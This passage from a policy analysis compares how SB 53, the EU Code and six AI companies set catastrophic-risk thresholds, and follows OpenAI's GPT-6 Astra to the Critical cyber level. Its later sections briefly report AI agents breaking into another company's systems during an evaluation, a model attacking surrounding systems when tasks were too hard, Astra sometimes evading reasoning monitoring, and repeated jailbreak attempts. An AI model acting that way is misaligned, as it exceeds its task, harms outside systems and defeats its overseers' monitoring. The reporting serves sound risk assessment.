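| Modelled or past event | Size | Would it meet SB 53's definition? |
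|---|---|---|
| Epidemic that a lone attacker starts with AI help | 2.5 million deaths on average | Yes, if the model gave expert-level help |
| Worm like NotPetya, with an exploit that AI helped a hacker write | About $10 billion | Large enough, but a person directed the attack |
| The same worm, if an AI system launched it without oversight | About $10 billion | Probably |
| Ransomware attack on a small company | About $0.8 million | No |
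| Account theft through phishing | $10,000 per success, $19.2 billion of added harm a year | No, because each incident is small |

Most of the $10 billion in the NotPetya rows is revenue that companies lost, which a court might not count as damage to property.

Both figures in the definition set a minimum severity, not a limit on risk. The law gives no number for probability, only the words "foreseeable and material", so one developer could accept a yearly chance of one in a thousand that its model contributes to such a catastrophe, and another could accept one in ten. The definition also puts an attack that kills 51 people in the same class as an epidemic that kills 2.5 million, although at equal probability the epidemic's expected deaths are about 49,000 times higher.

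SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish and follow a framework. The framework must describe how they set thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, how they apply safeguards, and how they review both when deciding whether to release a model. As in the EU, developers set the thresholds themselves. Unlike signatories of the Code, they don't have to determine that the remaining risk is acceptable before going ahead.

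California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. The EU's maximum fine is 3% of turnover, which comes to €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion.

SB 53 excludes harm from information that people could find in substantially similar form without an AI model. This is a rough baseline, since a developer isn't responsible for what a search engine would have provided. But the exclusion depends on whether the information is available, and the laboratory trials suggest that availability is a poor measure of what people can do with it. An AI model could add risk by helping a novice find, understand and apply instructions that were already public.

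The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. This should discourage companies from publishing estimates they don't believe. It may also discourage them from publishing numbers at all, because an opponent can check a probability of 0.1% against internal documents much more easily than a claim that the risk is "low".

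## How have AI developers responded?

The largest developers still base their decisions mainly on what an AI model can do. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU Code, and states in it that the company estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks and from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But it expresses these estimates as tiers that describe a model's abilities, and the sections on analysing and accepting risk contain no probabilities. The Code allows this. The document is only a public summary of the framework that OpenAI wrote for the Code, so the AI Office may have seen figures that the public has not.

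### Six companies' cyber thresholds

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) compares the cyber thresholds of six member companies as they stood in January 2026. The table shortens their wording and includes only one of Microsoft's four levels, "High".

| Company | What crosses the threshold | Stated in |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Helping a moderately skilled person to find valuable new software flaws and automate their exploitation | Ability |
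| Anthropic | Significantly enhancing or automating sophisticated, destructive cyberattacks | Ability |
| Google DeepMind | Enough uplift with high-impact cyberattacks "for additional expected harm at severe scale" | Harm, with no amount |
| Meta, first | Breaking into a well-protected company network automatically, from start to finish | Ability |
| Meta, second | Finding critical unknown flaws in popular software and exploiting them before defenders can fix them | Ability |
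| Meta, third | Widespread economic damage through large-scale fraud and scams | Harm, with no amount |
| Microsoft, High | Meaningful uplift to a low-to-medium skilled person's ability to carry out highly destructive attacks | Ability |
| OpenAI, High | Removing existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations | Ability |
| OpenAI, Critical | Exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or planning and carrying out novel attacks on such targets, without human help | Ability |

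The Forum classifies Google DeepMind's threshold as a capability threshold and all three of Meta's as outcome thresholds, whereas the last column of the table is based on each threshold's wording. The comparison does not include xAI.

Google DeepMind's phrase is the closest to the language of the risk models, but the threshold gives no probability or amount of harm, and readers can interpret it in two ways. Suppose that "severe" means at least $1 billion in harm, and that an AI model raises the yearly chance of a $100 billion blackout by 0.1 percentage points. The model stays below the threshold if "severe" describes the expected harm it adds, which is only $100 million a year, but crosses it if "severe" describes the harm from a single attack.

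Amazon's threshold is close to the hypothetical ability in Halstead and Righetti's worm survey, in which AI enables 25% of moderately skilled lone hackers to write elite exploits. Amazon gives no percentage, and its wording could describe one hacker in four or one in a hundred. In the worm model, if AI also makes the rest of the work easy, the yearly chance of a major worm from this group is about 21% in the first case and under 1% in the second.

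Meta's third threshold covers fraud against individuals, whom SaferAI's nine cyber models leave out.

### OpenAI's two definitions of a disaster

OpenAI's own policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), defines harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The 2023 version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, used the same economic figure but described the number of people harmed only as "many individuals".

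The definition includes neither a probability nor a period of time. OpenAI sets its thresholds at abilities that could "meaningfully increase" the risk of severe harm, but does not say how large an increase would be meaningful. If an attack would kill 5,000 people, an ability that raised its yearly chance by 0.01 percentage points would add an average of half a death a year, while one that raised it by 1 percentage point would add 50.

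The two thresholds in the definition also differ in size. At the $8.75 million per death that Righetti uses, 5,000 deaths correspond to about $44 billion, while "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, or about 23,000 deaths. A cyberattack would therefore have to do several times as much damage as a biological attack to count as severe.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also covers the smaller harms defined in California's law, which are more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The thresholds in the *Preparedness Framework* are at least 40 times higher for deaths and 200 times higher for damage. OpenAI explains that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently because the *Preparedness Framework* reflects the company's own evolving approach, which can go beyond the law. On the size of harm, however, the company's own definition is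 less strict than the law's.

Yet both documents contain nearly the same thresholds. The top two tiers for cyber and biological risk in the governance framework repeat the High and Critical levels almost word for word. If OpenAI had derived its thresholds from a limit on harm, limits this far apart would probably have led to different thresholds. OpenAI could reply that it chose thresholds low enough for both limits. But van der Merwe's work on the power grid suggests that attacks causing $10 billion of damage are much easier than attacks causing $100 billion, so the right threshold depends on the limit.

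### The biological thresholds

A model reaches OpenAI's High level for biology if it gives novices "meaningful" help in creating known biological or chemical threats, beyond what the tools available in 2021 could provide. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. A model reaches the Critical level if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process of making a biological threat when connected to laboratory equipment.

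OpenAI describes the resulting harm qualitatively. At the High level, it expects a significant rise in the likelihood and frequency of terrorist attacks with known agents, and at the Critical level, it warns that millions of people could die. Righetti's report gives numbers that OpenAI's description of the High level lacks, such as how many novices would attempt an attack and how many would succeed.

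OpenAI treats some models as having crossed a threshold when it cannot rule out that they have. Under that rule, whether the Active Site trial would clear a model depends on what counts as a "meaningful" gain. The trial would clear a model if "meaningful" meant a gain of 10 points on the core tasks, the threshold Righetti chose, because the 95% interval for its main measure excluded a gain that large. But the interval for a typical task ran up to 2.62 times the success rate without AI, so the trial would not clear a model if "meaningful" meant a doubling of that rate.

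Anthropic's numerical warning sign for biological risk is a doubling of the scores for laboratory plans. This also measures ability, and the company would need further assumptions to estimate deaths from it.

### Which baseline?

Companies compare their models with different baselines. OpenAI's High level for biology compares a model with the tools available in 2021. Amazon compares its models with "other publicly available research or tools", which keep improving. Fortune (2025) reported in April that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, which would make the rival's model the baseline.

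Suppose criminals would do $20 million of damage a year with 2021 tools, $45 million with the AI now on the market, and $50 million if a new model were also available.

| Baseline | Harm without the new model | Harm the new model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Tools of 2021 | $20 million | $30 million |
| AI now on the market | $45 million | $5 million |
| A rival's equally capable model, already released | $50 million | $0 |

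A developer that accepted at most $10 million of added harm would have to hold the model back under the first baseline but could release it under the other two. The second baseline is best for predicting the effect of a single release. But if six developers each released a model that added $5 million of harm, they would add $30 million together without any of them exceeding its limit.

The 2021 baseline avoids this problem because it is fixed. Researchers can also recreate it in a laboratory trial by giving one group internet access but no AI, as Active Site did. The baseline is much harder to use for cybercrime, where recent data already include the effects of AI.

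In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors. They warned that this could weaken standards across the industry.

### Anthropic's new policy

Anthropic's commitments have also come to depend on its competitors. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, set out the safeguards needed at each level of model ability to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

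Anthropic replaced that policy on 24 February 2026 with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic had dropped the promise and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The reasoning is the same as with a rival's released model, and if every developer accepts it, nobody pauses.

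The new policy also introduces Risk Reports and sets rules for how outside reviewers are chosen, when they get access and what their reviews must contain. A Risk Report would be a natural place for an estimate of expected harm, since an outside reviewer could question the assumptions behind it. Anthropic had revised the policy to version 3.4 by 8 July, so anyone comparing a decision with the rules has to check which version applied.

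### GPT-6 Astra reaches the Critical level

The most important recent determination concerns OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the first model that the company has placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity.

- February 2026: OpenAI deploys the first model that it treats as High in cybersecurity.
- 7 August: the company announces in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it cannot rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, which it has not yet released.
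- 18 August: OpenAI confirms that it is rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), because its models are approaching or reaching the critical thresholds in a document that mostly dates from 2023.
- 1 September: the company concludes in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra meets the Critical threshold.
- 3 September: OpenAI releases the model and confirms the level in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).
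- 18 November: the company reports in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it is holding back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

OpenAI first tested Astra on a public benchmark of writing exploits for known flaws, where it scored 100%. Because the model might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a second benchmark from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on these than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and discovered two previously unknown flaws during the test. In later assessments led by human experts, it found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system and turned them into working exploits.

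The threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", but OpenAI's post describes tests on very few. OpenAI may have unpublished evidence, but outsiders cannot check how it got from these results to "many". The judgement led OpenAI to classify the model at the stricter level, but outsiders would have been equally unable to check the opposite conclusion from the same evidence.

Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. After the first warning, the company delayed parts of Astra's development and continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It released the model 27 days after that warning. The 2025 framework did not set the standard for Critical safeguards, leaving it to a later date. OpenAI described what the safeguards had to cover in the same post that announced Astra's were good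 enough, so the public had no fixed standard to compare them with.

### Are the safeguards good enough?

OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". It supported this conclusion with test results but did not publish an estimate of the remaining harm. In one set of jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

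The number of attackers who get help would probably fall by less, because an attacker can try again. In RAND's trial, 40% of the people who met a refusal needed three or more further attempts, so many were willing to persist. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, an attacker who tried ten times would succeed at least once 59% of the time. Repeated attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other layers of defence, such as classifiers and stricter limits for accounts that it considers risky. Still, a refusal rate can't simply be used as the exposure figure in a harm model.

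Astra's most advanced cyber abilities are available at first only to a group of testers and later to more defenders through an access programme. The public gets a version with stricter safeguards.

Anterola and colleagues estimate that a public service with safety filters, running a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, would add $39.3 billion a year in cybercrime. That is 39 times their $1 billion limit but a fifth of OpenAI's $200 billion threshold for severe harm, so OpenAI and a critic could accept the same estimate and still disagree about releasing such a model. Most of the $39.3 billion also comes from many small crimes, and it isn't clear under either of OpenAI's documents that these count as a disaster.

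OpenAI also considers harm that involves no human attacker. In July 2026, its AI agents broke into another company's systems during a cyber evaluation. OpenAI then built tests of whether a model will attack the systems around it when its task is too hard. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI's post does not give the number of tests. If there were 100, Astra's result would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 3.6%.

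The misuse models leave out this kind of harm because they start with the number of people who attempt an attack. To estimate it, a modeller would have to start with the number of tasks the AI performs and the chance that it goes beyond its instructions in each. That chance may be tiny, but a widely used AI system performs a very large number of tasks. OpenAI monitors Astra's reasoning for signs of such behaviour, but found that Astra could sometimes evade this monitoring when testers instructed it to.

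### The industry's case for judgement

The Frontier Model Forum argues that capability thresholds are a reasonable compromise because capabilities are easier to measure than risk and are a better guide to risk than the amount of computation used in training. It considers risk thresholds hard to apply reliably because future risks are complex and uncertain.

The Forum also recommends that companies weigh several kinds of evidence when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, since one test is rarely conclusive. It names the weaknesses of each kind. For example, models may have seen the solutions to hacking puzzles in training, and simulated networks usually lack defenders. The Forum acknowledges that nobody yet knows which combination of evidence is enough.

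Judgement has one advantage over most published cyber models: it lets a company account for the benefits to defenders, which those models leave out. But unless the company states how much weight it gave those benefits, nobody else can tell whether they were large enough to justify the release.

Capability thresholds share the uncertainty that makes risk thresholds hard to apply, because they use terms such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift. The Forum concedes that developers have to judge what these terms mean and that this may make companies hard to compare. It also lists as an open question how test results translate into risk, which SaferAI's expert panels try to answer with numbers.

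The Forum's advice on planning for threats resembles the first steps of SaferAI's method. The Forum advises companies to describe the attacker, the steps of the attack and the estimated impact, to find the steps where attackers most often get stuck, and to consider matching each threat to benchmark scores. A company that followed this advice would still need the number of attempts and the probability of success at each step.

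The Forum notes two further gaps that the risk models can help to assess:

- The frameworks concentrate on low-skilled attackers and generally leave out the most capable groups, such as state agencies. The biological and worm models partly support this focus, because AI adds most of its risk through people who could not succeed without it. But in Righetti's baseline, people with PhDs account for three quarters of the risk, and in the worm model nearly all of it comes from states.
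- Companies have not settled whether to count many small attacks together or only help with one very large attack. Under Anterola and colleagues' assumptions the answer decides the outcome, since common crime accounts for 73% of the harm they estimate.

### SaferAI's scores

Stelling and colleagues, who mostly work at SaferAI, assessed the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria. They took the criteria from risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The table also gives the score of a hypothetical company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion.

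| Area | Median | Best of the twelve on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Companies have the least to learn from each other about risk analysis. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can copy governance practices from other industries, but that risk analysis for advanced AI may need methods researchers are still developing.

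Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Stelling and colleagues want each company to state its limit as a probability and severity of harm. They argue that a company without a stated limit still sets one implicitly through its choice of safeguards, and that a number makes it easier for outsiders to notice when standards weaken. They also found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification.

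Few companies described independent checks on their decisions. Only Anthropic described in any detail an executive responsible for risk, and seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit. Such checks would matter more if companies began to use harm estimates, because a company with a product to release has an incentive to choose favourable inputs.

The scores measure what companies promise in writing, which may be more or less than what they do, and the scoring is partly subjective. The criteria come from a risk management framework whose lead author, Siméon Campos, is also an author of the assessment. Murray, the assessment's corresponding author, also led SaferAI's cyber modeling. A company that believes harm estimates are too unreliable to use will score badly on risk tolerance, so that score partly reflects a disagreement about method. The assessment predates Anthropic's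 new February 2026 policy.

### Safety cases and shared limits

OpenAI's latest proposals move towards more structured arguments and common standards. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to document safety in a structured way before they continue certain major training runs. Ideally, they would write a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-backed argument about risk like those used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and doubts that safety cases can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new and unexpected abilities appear as models improve. By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release.

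A safety case could compare an estimate of expected harm with a limit, but OpenAI's early guidelines concentrate instead on technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of incidents in which a model acted against its developers' intentions.

Late in 2026 OpenAI also proposed that the whole industry agree on limits, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before exceeding each successive level of ability, so that a cautious company would not fall behind. Anterola and colleagues' common floor has a similar aim. OpenAI suggested assessing ability with perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, together with other tests. It regards perplexity as its closest approximation to a model's IQ.

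A shared scale of this kind would make companies easier to compare, and they could no longer argue that a rival has looser rules. But perplexity is an even less direct measure of harm than a hacking benchmark. Two models with the same score could differ in how well they write exploits, and the score would not change if a developer published the weights instead of selling access to vetted customers.
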